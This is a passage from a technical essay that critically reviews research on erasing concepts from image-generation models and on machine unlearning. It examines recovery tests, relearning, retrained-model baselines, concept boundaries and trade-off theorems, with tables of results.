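| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 86.7 | 0.0 | 82.3 |
| SSD | 1.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 38.6 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 27.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
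| Bad-T | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For both classes, the same eight of the twelve methods exceeded 80% in at least one layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class. They attribute the retraining result to features that persist from pretraining, which is plausible because ImageNet-21K contains many birds. The retrained model had therefore been trained on images of birds, though only in pretraining, so it isn't an example of a model that never learned the concept.

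This explanation has a problem, though. When researchers adapt a pretrained network to ten new classes, they normally give it a new output layer. If Jang and colleagues did so, the retrained model's output for "bird" had never been trained on an example of a bird. Pretraining could have supplied features for feathers and beaks, but not the link from them to this output. The extreme values may instead have pushed the activations so far from the nine familiar classes that only the unused output was left. The factor of ten makes such values likely. A feature at 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one ends up at 15.5. Adding random directions of the same size would test this, but Jang and colleagues don't report such a control.

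The researchers regard the 0% for EU-K as effective deletion, their term for removal from every layer. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022), which introduced EU-K, describes it as retraining the last few layers from scratch while freezing the earlier ones. The frozen layers keep their weights, so whatever they represented about birds is still there. If the researchers intervene in a frozen layer, the original and unlearned values are identical, so their difference is zero and multiplying it by ten changes nothing. If they intervene in a retrained layer, the result shows only that the new layers don't respond to the old features. The 0% doesn't show deletion throughout the network in either case.

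### From response to retention

To infer from a recovery that the edited model kept the concept, we need to know that the model didn't produce the concept beforehand, that what we recovered is the concept, and that it came from the model rather than from the injected activations.

SAE-Audit checks the starting point case by case. In Jang and colleagues' study, that starting point sometimes doesn't hold. After their simplest method, which only trains the model further on the other classes, the model still recognised 46.9% of the birds before any intervention, so a later score of 94% is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. Whether the concept itself came back depends on the target, as the recognisable cats and the bicycle frames show.

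The hardest question is where the recovered concept comes from, because both studies supply information from a model that has the concept. Jang and colleagues take the injected values from the original model's response to the same picture that the unlearned model has to classify, so the injection nearly contains the answer. Shi and colleagues use the same direction for every prompt, which contains no information about a particular picture but still carries the concept. In an early version of their test, they added the cat direction while an edited model drew from prompts about dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 of 40 without the direction. Testing random directions doesn't resolve this problem, because they contain no information about cats. It rules out only the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

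However, the researchers add the single direction equally at every position and denoising step, so it can't specify where the ears go or how the cat sits. The edited model has to supply those details, and it did in half of the rated pictures. But it may not need to have kept anything specific to cats, because a model that has learned about dogs, foxes and fur could perhaps draw a passable cat if the injected direction supplied the difference. Shi and colleagues leave open how much of the concept remains after erasure.

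In these tests, four other methods changed only cross-attention, as UCE does, so recovering a concept only confirms what was already known, that the unchanged layers still work. ESD-u is a better test because it does change those layers. At the largest-response sites, its mean success rate works out at 0.28, compared with 0.43 for the other five methods. Five of its 13 concepts met the criterion at those sites, and none met it at the most consistent sites. Some of the ability to draw bicycles and trucks seems to remain after ESD-u, unless the injected direction supplied it.

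One side result is less open to the objection. In another early version, Shi and colleagues passed the edited model's activations through the SAEs and back without adding any direction. After a UCE edit, this alone brought the cat back in 16 to 34% of pictures, depending on the SAE. The ordinary prompt was the only instruction to draw a cat. However, the SAEs were trained on the original model's activations for cats and dogs, so they may have pulled the edited model's activations back towards those.

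Failure to recover a concept is even weaker evidence, because it rules out only the directions, sites and strengths that the researchers tried. After an ESD-u edit, the selected features never recovered Monet. A simpler direction, the average difference between all the activations with and without the target, was used at the same sites and made the detector find Monet in 88% of pictures. Styles in general responded better to this direction than to the selected features (0.37 compared with 0.24), perhaps because a style affects too much of the picture for a few dozen features to carry it. The direction mostly restored brushwork without the composition. In the new cat scenes, features selected by another method's rule raised the count from 8 to 21 of 48, matching the original model. If Shi and colleagues had tried only their own features, they would have underestimated how strongly the edited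 model responds.

### Evidence that could settle the question

As with inversion, the control should be a model that never learned the target, but it has to share most of its training with the original. Networks trained separately arrange their features differently, so a direction that represents "cat" in one may represent nothing in another. Injecting that direction into the control would then fail for a reason unrelated to cats, and the edited model would look as if it had kept more of the concept than it had.

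Researchers could get around this by designing a new object, teaching it to a copy of the original model with a little extra training, and extracting the direction for it from the copy. They would then inject that direction into the unmodified original, which has never learned the object but still shares most of its features with the copy. If the original drew the object in 10 of 20 pictures, the same result for cats in the edited model would not be evidence that it had kept the concept. If the original drew the object in only 1 of 20, most of a 10-in-20 result for cats would have to come from something the edited model had kept.

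Random controls need some care too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying an interpretability method to many randomised versions of a network and counting how often one of them does as well as the real network. With $B$ random versions, of which $b$ do at least as well, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

The same count works for random directions. Shi and colleagues drew 16 in a follow-up comparison, so the lowest possible p-value for a single pair is 1/17, or about 6%. Their significance tests compare pictures made with the selected direction to pictures made with one random direction. This makes it unlikely that a few chance pictures caused the difference, but it doesn't show how unusual the selected direction is among directions of the same size. *The Dead Salmons* also notes that different kinds of randomisation test different hypotheses.

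Looking inside an edited model could reveal more if researchers compared it with several models that never learned the target. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers from scratch without one class. They measured how similarly different networks arrange pictures of that class, with 1 meaning identically. The retrained models averaged 0.80 when compared with another model retrained in the same way. The original model scored 0.58 against them, and a model unlearned with SSD scored 0.60, although its accuracy on the class was 0%. By this measure, SSD had barely moved the model towards one that never saw the class.

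A low score doesn't always mean that the class is still there. UNSIR scored 0.02, far below even the original model, because it had badly damaged the network, leaving accuracy on the other classes at 28%. Yong and colleagues therefore conclude only that a model outside the range of the retrained ones differs detectably from a model that never saw the class. A model inside the range may still have kept something that the measure doesn't detect.

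## Relearning and the model that never learned the concept

Another way to compare an edited model with one that never learned the target concept is to train both on a few pictures of it. If the target is cats and the edit only suppressed them, the edited model should need less training to draw cats again than the other model needs to learn to draw them. However, most relearning studies train only the edited model and treat a quick recovery as proof that the concept was still there.

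Liu and Zhang (2025) make this argument about ESD and UCE in *Erased or Dormant?*. They erased ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then retrained the edited models in two ways. One used example pictures of the target and took 500 steps, and the other reversed ESD's training objective and took about 200. With the cassette player as the target, each method took under seven minutes on one graphics card. The table shows how often ResNet-50 recognised the erased object, averaged over the ten objects.

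| Erased with | Original model (%) | After erasure (%) | After reversed training (%) | After training on examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Liu and Zhang conclude that both ESD and UCE suppress concepts without eliminating them. This was already clear for UCE, but the retraining results are weak evidence for it. After the UCE edit, training on examples raised recognition of chain saws to 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for the original model, so the edited model must have learned something new from the pictures. With golf balls, the same training lowered recognition from 68.5% to 15.0%. For styles, the average CLIP score after ESD and training on examples was 0.67, about three times the original model's 0.22. When training can take a model so far past the original's scores, we can't tell how much of a recovery comes from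 knowledge that survived the edit. Liu and Zhang don't say how many pictures they used, which would help in judging this.

The reversed training needs no example pictures, but it may still teach the edited model to draw the object. It computes its training targets from a model's predictions for the object's name, and the paper is ambiguous about which model makes those predictions. The notation suggests the original model, while the text refers to signals within the edited one. If the original supplies the targets, the edited model is copying a model that can draw the object, and a model that had never learned the object could learn it the same way.

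*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports that three pairs of images were enough to bring back a significant portion of an erased concept, and takes this as a sign that the model had retained it. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a model that never had the concept would be to learn it from the same images. Suppose that in a given test, 95% of models that retained a concept despite erasure would relearn it, and 80% of models that never had it would learn it. A successful result would then multiply the odds that the concept survived by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2.

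### Learning to paint from photographs

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built the kind of model these studies lack. They trained an image generator from scratch on 9.11 million photographs, after removing pictures whose captions or CLIP scores suggested art. They also replaced Stable Diffusion's text encoder with BERT, a language model trained only on text, because CLIP might have brought in visual knowledge of art. In a sample of 10,000 of the remaining photographs, they found 71 with some kind of artwork, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. They found no paintings in the sample, so the whole collection could still contain up to about 2,700. By their estimate, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had trained on more than 191 million images with art in them.

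The researchers then trained a small adapter for the model on between 9 and 50 paintings by each of 17 artists, for 1,000 steps per artist. The resulting pictures averaged 0.34 on a measure of similarity to the artist's real work, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion when the prompt named the artist. In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred the adapted model's imitation of the style. Its pictures matched the content of the prompt slightly less well (0.21 compared with 0.26). The painter Alan Kenny, who let the researchers train on 11 of his works, found the compositions weak but recognised himself in the results "very strongly".

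A few paintings and a short training run can teach a style to a model that has almost certainly never seen it, so the same kind of recovery after an ESD or UCE edit doesn't show that the style was still in the model. Ren and colleagues also trained an adapter for Stable Diffusion on the same paintings. Participants rated the two models about equally at restyling existing pictures, although Stable Diffusion had seen vastly more art. The quality a model reaches after training therefore appears to be weak evidence of what it had learned before. Both models trained for a fixed number of steps, so these experiments don't show whether Stable Diffusion would have reached that quality in fewer. They also don't cover objects, and a French horn may be harder to learn from a few examples than a painting style.

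Tests that did not change the weights separated the two models much better. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture during generation without any training, scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the model trained on photographs. Ren and colleagues also searched for a text embedding that would produce Van Gogh's style. The search succeeded on Stable Diffusion but failed on their photograph-trained model.

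That failure is a control for the embedding searches described earlier, which usually brought the target back after a UCE edit. If such a search can't reproduce Van Gogh's style in a model that never learned it, then success in an edited model is good evidence that some of it survived the edit. But the control is limited because it covers only one artist, relies on example pictures, and compares models with different text encoders.

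### Comparing speeds

Researchers in machine unlearning, the wider field of making trained models forget data, have long used a retrained model as their standard. They train a new model from scratch without the data and ask whether the unlearned model behaves like it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) was an early study to use this target, and it also compared how long different models took to relearn. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a measure called the Anamnesis Index, which in essence is a ratio:

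$$\text{AIN}=\frac{\text{training the unlearned model needs to relearn the data}}{\text{training the retrained model needs to learn them}}$$

Both models have to come within a set margin of the original model's accuracy. A value near 1 indicates good unlearning, and a value well below 1 suggests some information remains. A value well above 1 is also a bad sign, because it may mean the unlearning changed too much.

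Results with such a control are mixed. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made image generators forget one class, such as a particular handwritten digit, and compared them with models retrained on the remaining data. The unlearned model relearned the forgotten class more slowly than the retrained model learned it when the data were digits, but faster when they were photographs of faces. They take the faster relearning to mean that the model still encoded the forgotten data.

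Yong and colleagues gave their image classifiers five examples of the forgotten class. Models unlearned with two methods, SSD and POUR-D, recovered earlier than the retrained models, so they had probably kept something useful. For SSD, this agrees with the paper's similarity measure. A model unlearned with a third method, Amnesiac, didn't recover within the training allowed. Damage to the model can't easily explain this, since its accuracy on the other classes was still 97.9%. More likely, the unlearning had taught it wrong answers that the new training had to undo before it could relearn the class. Such a model differs from one that never saw the class because it resists relearning more strongly.

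Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, instead try to make relearning as slow as possible. Their measure adds up the remaining error over the whole of the relearning:

$$\text{delay}=\int_0^\infty\big[\text{error}(t)-\text{lowest error}\big]\,dt$$

If the excess error starts at $E$ and falls exponentially at a rate $k$, the delay is $E/k$, so it depends on both the initial error and how fast the model learns. Two models that both learn at a rate of 0.1 per step have delays of 8 and 4 if their excess errors start at 0.8 and 0.4. A model so damaged that it can hardly learn anything would have the longest delay and so score best.

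Tran and Woo compared eight versions of ESD and SalUn for erasing explicit content from Stable Diffusion. The relearning delays ranged only from 507 to 538. Adding noise to the weights during ESD's training roughly halved the rate of explicit images but also shortened the delay from 538 to 524. Noise had tended to lengthen the delay in image classifiers, and Tran and Woo suspect that the choice of training algorithm explains the reversal. The comparison did not include a retrained image generator, so these delays can't establish whether the content survived.

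### Recovery without pictures of the target

*Erased but Recoverable* avoids the need for a retrained model by fine-tuning the edited model on images unrelated to the erased concept. The researchers erased either a gun or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained the edited model on four photographs of a dog for 200 steps. They did this with three common fine-tuning techniques and tested whether the erased concept had returned. The dog photographs contain no information about guns or Van Gogh's style, so a model that had never learned these concepts would have nothing to recover. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced the erased concept, with the range over the three techniques. SHACE is the researchers' own method.

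| Method | Gun before | Gun after | Van Gogh before | Van Gogh after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 6–24 | 2 | 6–10 |
| UCE | 8 | 10–14 | 2 | 2–6 |
| SHACE | 0 | 2–6 | 0 | 0–6 |

Every rate in the table is an even percentage, which suggests that each test used 50 prompts. ESD's rise from 2% to 24% would then be from 1 picture to 12, and chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 500 tests. This is better evidence of suppression than any result from relearning on pictures of the target. The rise for Van Gogh, from 1 picture to at most 5, could more easily be due to chance, although ESD's rate rose with all three techniques.

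SHACE freezes 30 attention heads during the erasure, choosing those that ordinary fine-tuning changes least. This is meant to stop later training from restoring these heads and the concept with them. After the dog training, the gun came back in 34% of images when no heads had been frozen, compared with 6% when SHACE had frozen the most stable ones. But freezing 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable, reduced this to 4%. Freezing some heads clearly helps, but their stability doesn't seem to be the reason, at least for ordinary prompts. Against one kind of hostile prompt, freezing the most stable heads worked better (16%, compared with 42% and 38% for the other two choices), though most of that advantage existed before the dog training.

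The researchers acknowledge that no current method guarantees protection against direct relearning from pictures of the target. The standard of the retrained model doesn't require that protection. A model that never learned Van Gogh's style can learn it from a few paintings, so an edited model meets the standard if it learns the style equally slowly.

### A zebra made of horses and stripes

The strong criterion asks for more than this. Suppose a developer trains an image generator on captioned photographs that include horses and striped objects, but no zebras and no mention of them. The model has never learned the concept. Someone then asks for "a white horse with black stripes", and the picture looks much like a zebra. This model meets the standard of the retrained model by definition. Here is how it does on the five versions of the strong criterion:

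| Version | Does the model meet it for zebras? |
|---|---|
| Name-level | Roughly, if the unfamiliar word "zebra" affects pictures about as the neutral word does |
| Text-level | No, because a description is enough |
| Input-level | No, for the same reason |
| Activation-level | No, because the activations for the description differ from those for a plain horse |
| Training-level | Probably not, because a few photographs should teach it zebras |

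An edit that met all five would therefore have to make the model worse at zebras than a model that had never seen one. It could do so only by interfering with horses, stripes or the ability to combine them, which makes it hard to leave neighbouring concepts unaffected.

Real models that never saw the data show similar behaviour. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) reports that a classifier retrained without rockets still classified some rockets correctly, because they resemble other vehicles. In *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a language model retrained without certain facts about an author still gave the author's gender and birthplace correctly, but couldn't answer a question about the parents' occupations.

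Tests for individual training pictures can go wrong in the same way. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) retrained image classifiers ten times without a set of pictures and tested whether each model seemed to have trained on them. For 10% of the pictures, the test gave the wrong answer for all ten models. Random guessing would have produced this result for 0.1%. Something about those pictures evidently makes a model respond as if it had trained on them, even when it hasn't.

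The question about the parents' occupations suggests a better test for zebras. A zebra has an upright mane and horizontal stripes on its legs. A model trained on horses and stripes but never on zebras would be unlikely to draw either detail. If an edited model includes these details when the prompt mentions only a horse with stripes, they probably come from its training on zebras. If it draws a horse with a striped coat and a flowing mane, it may have lost the concept, even if a classifier labels the image "zebra".

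The right standard depends on the purpose of the erasure. A painter who wants her work out of a model can reasonably ask for the model that would have existed without it. A company that must prevent users from producing a certain kind of picture may need a stricter standard, because even a model retrained without such pictures may let users assemble one from permitted parts.

### When the gap gives the concept away

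An edit can also fail the retrained-model standard by removing too much. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* repeats an example from Chundawat and colleagues, in which a classifier labels a Boeing as a mushroom even though it recognises other aircraft. A model that had never seen a Boeing would presumably have called it some kind of aircraft, so the mushroom label reveals that the classifier was edited. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* measured a similar effect. A classifier retrained without 100 pictures still got 71% of them right, while a method that hid their class got none right.

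The weights of an edited image generator can reveal the erased concept even more directly. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, present a tool called TRACER (unrelated to Carter's TRACE) that compares an edited model's weights with the original's. It looks for the words whose vectors the change affects most. In its simplest form, the share of a change $\Delta W$ that a word with a vector $x$ of length 1 accounts for is

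$$\frac{\|\Delta W\,x\|^2}{\|\Delta W\|^2}$$

where $\|\Delta W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. In the two-number example from earlier, with the target at (1, 0) and the neutral word at (0.6, 0.8), the three edits give these shares:

| Edit | Target's share (%) | Neutral word's share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE's algorithm | 100 | 36 |
| Proposition 3.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Protecting the neutral word | 64 | 0 |

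The first and third edits reveal the target. The second moves both words by the same amount, so it doesn't show which one someone wanted to erase.

Real edits affect many matrices and often several concepts. TRACER combines the matrices, picks the word that explains most of the change, and repeats this on the remaining change until no word stands out. It doesn't generate any pictures. For image generators, it identified the exact set of erased objects in 94 to 100% of the edited models in every setting, without needing the number of objects as input. With UCE, it did so for up to 20 objects erased at once. When Deng and colleagues instead compared pictures from before and after the edit, they found only 16% of the targets in models from which ESD had erased five, even though they supplied the number. They point out that if a company has erased particular people for privacy reasons, the edit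 can reveal who they were.

This doesn't violate Carter's criterion, which concerns whether one model distinguishes two prompts while it generates pictures. TRACER compares two models, and the edited one might be unable to draw or recognise the target. A criterion that ruled out every such comparison would also contradict itself, because if an edit removes cats and leaves everything else unchanged, anyone with both models can discover the target by trying enough words. The same is true of a model retrained from scratch without cats, although its weights would differ from the original's almost everywhere and TRACER would probably find no clear pattern in them.

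By the standard of the retrained model, a detectable gap counts against an edit if retraining wouldn't have left the same gap. That standard conflicts here with Carter's condition, because Theorem 3.1 requires the edited model to give "cat" and "object" the same keys and values. In a model that had never learned about cats, "cat" would be an unfamiliar word with its own keys and values. Someone with only the edited weights could find the matching pair by comparing all the words in the vocabulary, and this would be easier the more exactly the edit met Carter's condition.

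## Where a concept ends and what its removal costs

Determining whether a model has lost the concept of a cat requires first deciding which pictures count as cats. Carter's conditions refer to a word instead, and they leave prompts such as "a kitten" unclassified.

Benchmarks differ on where a concept ends. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark with 206 concepts, treats "kitten" as another way of asking for a cat, so a model that draws a kitten after cats are erased has failed. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) lists kittens among the neighbouring concepts that a model should still draw, so the same picture counts as a success. "No distinguishable representation" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the concept includes.

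### Three disputed boundaries

If "cat" is read broadly, it includes kittens, and complete erasure has to remove cats of every age, breed and colour. It also has to change what the model draws for more general words. The original model sometimes draws a cat for "a pet", and the edited one would have to produce the same mix of pets without the cats. If "cat" means only adult cats, the model has to keep whiskers, paws and fur to draw kittens, so it would keep nearly everything it needs to draw an adult cat.

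Van Gogh's style is hard to separate from Edvard Munch's because the two share features. Wei and colleagues' description of Van Gogh's style mentions sunflowers, cypress trees, thick paint, complementary colours and psychological intensity. Sunflowers are a subject rather than a style, and Munch's paintings are also psychologically intense. Removing every listed feature would damage the model's ability to imitate Munch and many other painters, while removing only the combination would leave each feature in the model. Even the comparison with a model that never learned Van Gogh is unclear, because someone has to decide whether that model's training data may include painters who learned from him.

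In practice, erasing a style badly damages similar ones. Across EMMA's 40 styles, a classifier recognised the styles most similar to the target in 69% of the original model's pictures. This fell to 20% after ESD erased the target, 30% after UCE and 58% after MACE.

For nudity, the boundary depends on context. An unclothed body may appear in pornography, in an anatomy textbook or as Michelangelo's *David*. If the concept covers every unclothed body, erasing it removes the textbook and the statue as well. A narrower definition requires the model to keep the ability to draw unclothed bodies and block only some combinations of body, pose and setting, which is suppression by design. EMMA's results for seven kinds of unsafe content, including nudity, show a similar trade-off. ESD reduced unsafe pictures from 53% to 20% when the prompt named the content, but recognition of harmless look-alikes fell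 from 63% to 48%. UCE left recognition of the look-alikes almost unchanged at 62%, but 38% of the pictures were still unsafe.

### Red birds and wooden cars

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) offers one explicit way to define where a concept ends, using a tree of concepts. It sorts 79 everyday objects from COCO into 11 broader classes, such as vehicles and furniture. A prompt can give an object one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or leave out any of these attributes, which makes $4^3=64$ prompts per object and 5,056 in total. Erasing a concept should remove everything below it in the tree and preserve everything else. For example, erasing "car" should also remove "a small red wooden car", and erasing "vehicle" should remove both.

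The researchers applied six methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four pictures per prompt. CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures then checked the results, and the four mostly agreed. The table gives CLIP's percentages. (SPM adds a small adapter that blocks the concept.)

| Method | Variants that should vanish | Concepts to preserve | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
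| Unedited model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

After erasure with RECE or AdvUnlearn, the two most effective methods, models still drew 23 to 25% of the variants. Failures increased with distance from the target, measured by either the similarity of the text embeddings or the number of added attributes. In one example, every method stopped the model from drawing "a bird" but not "a red bird". The text encoder mixes "red" into the vector for "bird", which probably explains why an edit fitted to the plain word only partly covers the longer phrase.

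Erasing broader targets failed almost completely. After the methods had erased "vehicle", CLIP still detected a vehicle in 92 to 95% of the pictures for cars, buses and their variants, compared with 96% before. For seven of the 11 classes, every method left the rate above 80%. How serious this is depends on where the concept's boundary is drawn. Someone who wants no food in the pictures will object to a large pizza, but name-level erasure of "food" isn't meant to affect the word "pizza". The tree can also be too strict, since a small red wooden car is probably a toy and a person who asked for no vehicles might not mind it.

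Erasure did the most damage to the concepts meant to be preserved when they were close to the target. After erasing "blue couch", for instance, none of the methods could draw a blue chair. The overall losses are surprisingly large compared with those in EMMA, which also uses COCO objects and Stable Diffusion 1.4. In that benchmark, UCE and MACE still drew randomly chosen other objects in 93% and 92% of pictures. The attributes in the longer prompts may explain some of the difference, since a picture that shows a bus might still fail as "a large green metallic bus".

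The last column comes from prompts that pair the target with another object, such as "a wooden bench and a bird". After "bench" was erased, the attribute often moved to the other object, producing a wooden bird. This happened 17 to 26 percentage points more often than in the unedited model. But Carter's condition would compare the edited model's pictures with the original model's pictures for "a wooden object and a bird". With no bench to attach to, "wooden" might often have ended up on the bird in those pictures too. Saha and colleagues didn't test that, so part of this side effect may be what the condition requires.

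Erasing all 63 variants of "couch" at once left models that still generated couches. Erasing them one after another worked better, but the list is finite only because the benchmark has three attributes with three values each.

### Descriptions, neighbours and groups

EMMA extends the test to prompts that never name the target. ChatGPT wrote short and long descriptions of each concept, for example describing a dog as a loyal companion with a wagging tail. The table shows how often a classifier found the intended object, averaged over 79 targets.

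| Model | Target, by name (%) | Target, by long description (%) | Random other objects (%) | Similar objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 38.3 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 26.2 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 29.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

After MACE erases a concept, the model almost never draws it when prompted by name, but still draws it for 29.5% of the long descriptions. The original model drew it for only 76.8% of them, so MACE cuts the rate by more than half, which shows that its effect extends beyond the name. MACE also lowers scores on similar objects, such as motorbikes when bicycles are erased, by 15 points.

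In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of damage for 25 concepts in five groups, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. They erased one concept at a time and generated 500 pictures of each of the others. The damage stayed mostly within the erased concept's own group. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), which almost any erasure damaged, perhaps because the original model already drew them poorly. Erasing A could also harm B more than erasing B harmed A.

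Erasing "Van Gogh" or "nudity" barely affected the 25 other concepts. This is only slightly reassuring, because those 25 include no paintings or people, which are the most likely to be damaged.

The choice of neutral word made a large difference. Mapping the target to a synonym changed little else but erased the target poorly, while mapping it to an unrelated word or an empty prompt harmed neighbouring concepts. Mapping it to a closely related concept worked best, such as replacing English springers with Clumber spaniels. That suits someone who wants to remove one breed, but it also fails if the goal is to remove all dogs.

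Erasing many related concepts can also damage the broader concept they belong to. Tu and colleagues found that after 30 kinds of bird were erased, models edited with MACE and two other methods no longer drew coherent pictures for "bird" itself. To prevent this, they write each weight change as a product $\Delta W=AB$, fix $B$ so that it maps the embeddings of "bird" to zero, and train only $A$, which should leave the keys and values for "bird" unchanged. The CLIP score for such parent concepts rose from 25.2 with ordinary adapters to 26.2. But freezing a random $B$ already gave 26.1, so most of the gain came from training fewer weights and little from the choice of $B$. No technique can preserve "bird" once every kind of bird has been erased, because every picture of a bird shows some kind of bird.

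### A cat and a dog that share fur

These results fit a common argument that complete erasure must damage other abilities, but a small example shows that sharing a feature doesn't make this damage inevitable. According to the argument, concepts share features, as cats and dogs share fur, so removing everything that distinguishes the target also removes shared features. This harms other concepts and lowers specificity.

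Three numbers can describe each animal: one for fur, one for traits that only cats have, and one for traits that only dogs have. A cat is $(1,1,0)$, a dog is $(1,0,1)$ and the neutral word "object" is $(0,0,0)$. To make "cat" equivalent to "object", an edit has to change the cat's numbers to $(0,0,0)$.

| Edit | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Remove the direction of the cat vector | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 1) |
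| Remove fur and cat traits | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Subtract a whole cat in proportion to the cat traits | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

Removing the cat's direction also removes half of the dog's fur, and removing both of the cat's features removes all of it. A third edit, $x\mapsto x-x_2\,(1,1,0)$, where $x_2$ is the amount of cat traits, removes the cat completely and leaves the dog unchanged. This edit only requires the target to have some trait that the other concepts lack.

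The last edit would still damage concepts more closely related to the erased one. A lynx with half the cat traits would lose half a unit of fur, which fits the finding that damage is mostly local. A concept with no traits of its own, like the zebra made of a horse and stripes, is only the sum of its parts, and a linear edit can't send that sum to zero and leave every part unchanged.

The example also depends on what we mean by removal. After the last edit, the network still represents fur, because it needs fur to generate dogs. That is a problem only if complete erasure means that the model must lose every feature a cat requires. Under that definition, erasing cats unavoidably makes the model generate hairless dogs.

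Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, calculated the lowest possible cost for classifiers of objects, faces and speakers. They considered linear edits that treat every input alike, and measured the cost by the squared change in the scores of the classes to keep. Under their assumptions the minimum is

$$\sum_i \rho_i\cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the directions to remove and those that the remaining classes use, and $\rho_i$ measures how strongly they use them. The cost is zero only if all the angles are right angles. In the example, if we remove the cat vector and keep the dog's score, it is $2\times\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, which the first edit in the table achieves.

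The last edit seems to fall below this minimum because the formula assumes that inputs from the remaining classes vary equally in every direction, including along the cat traits, but the dog has no cat traits. Cai and colleagues also give a version for unequal variation, in which the minimum falls towards zero as cat traits become rarer among the remaining inputs. In their classifiers, however, the directions that separated the forgotten classes lay almost entirely within those that the remaining classes used, so the minimum was above zero.

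Their method avoids most of the harm to other classes by removing the directions only when an input looks like a forgotten class. A perfect detector would avoid all of it. But the detector has to recognise the forgotten class, so the method gives up activation-level and training-level erasure, as does the imagined layer that turns forming cats into dogs.

### Do the trade-off theorems hold?

Wang and colleagues claim a lower limit on the damage for any method, linear or not:

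$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, and $\gamma$ bounds the average shift in the activations for prompts about other concepts. The overlap $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy, and $L$ limits how fast the probability of producing a concept can change as the activations move. The first step of the proof is sound. If a prompt used to produce the target every time and now does so with probability at most $\varepsilon$, its activations must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

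The proof then assumes that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap. But $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, so it is a poor guide to where the other concepts' prompts fall. For dogs, Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ at 0.89 and find five neighbours. Their vocabulary has 64 concepts besides dogs, so even if every prompt about the five neighbours fell in the overlap and no others did, the share would be 5/64, or about 8%. The appendix states the assumption explicitly, but the reason it gives, that prompts spread evenly over each region, doesn't support the assumption.

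The five neighbours are puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs in the ordinary sense of the word. Since the definition of $\varepsilon$ covers all prompts, including "a labrador", completely erasing dogs in that sense means losing all five, which counts as damage in the theorem.

The same confusion affects the experiments. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods, and none erased more than 90% of the targets while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. Their clearest evidence that overlap matters is that STEREO preserved fewer neighbours when $\kappa$ was higher. The table also shows the score a perfect method could achieve if it had to erase every kind of the target as well, such as cubs when the target is bears.

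| Target | Overlap $\kappa$ | Neighbours that aren't kinds of the target | Best possible score (%) | STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 6 of 6 | 100 | 32 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 4 of 5 | 80 | 28 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 3 of 7 | 43 | 15 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 1 of 5 | 20 | 14 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 2 |

A perfect method would produce the same ranking, so the ranking can't show that overlap causes unwanted damage. STEREO did cause unwanted damage, losing most of the palaces and big cats it should have kept. Across five more targets and four methods, the average score fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

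The overlap also changes during generation. For castles it fell from 0.77 at step 10 of 50, close to the figure for cats, to 0.27 at step 25. At the earlier step, a castle may look much like any other large building. If overlap does make erasure more damaging, a criterion that covers every denoising step requires erasure even at the steps where overlap is highest.

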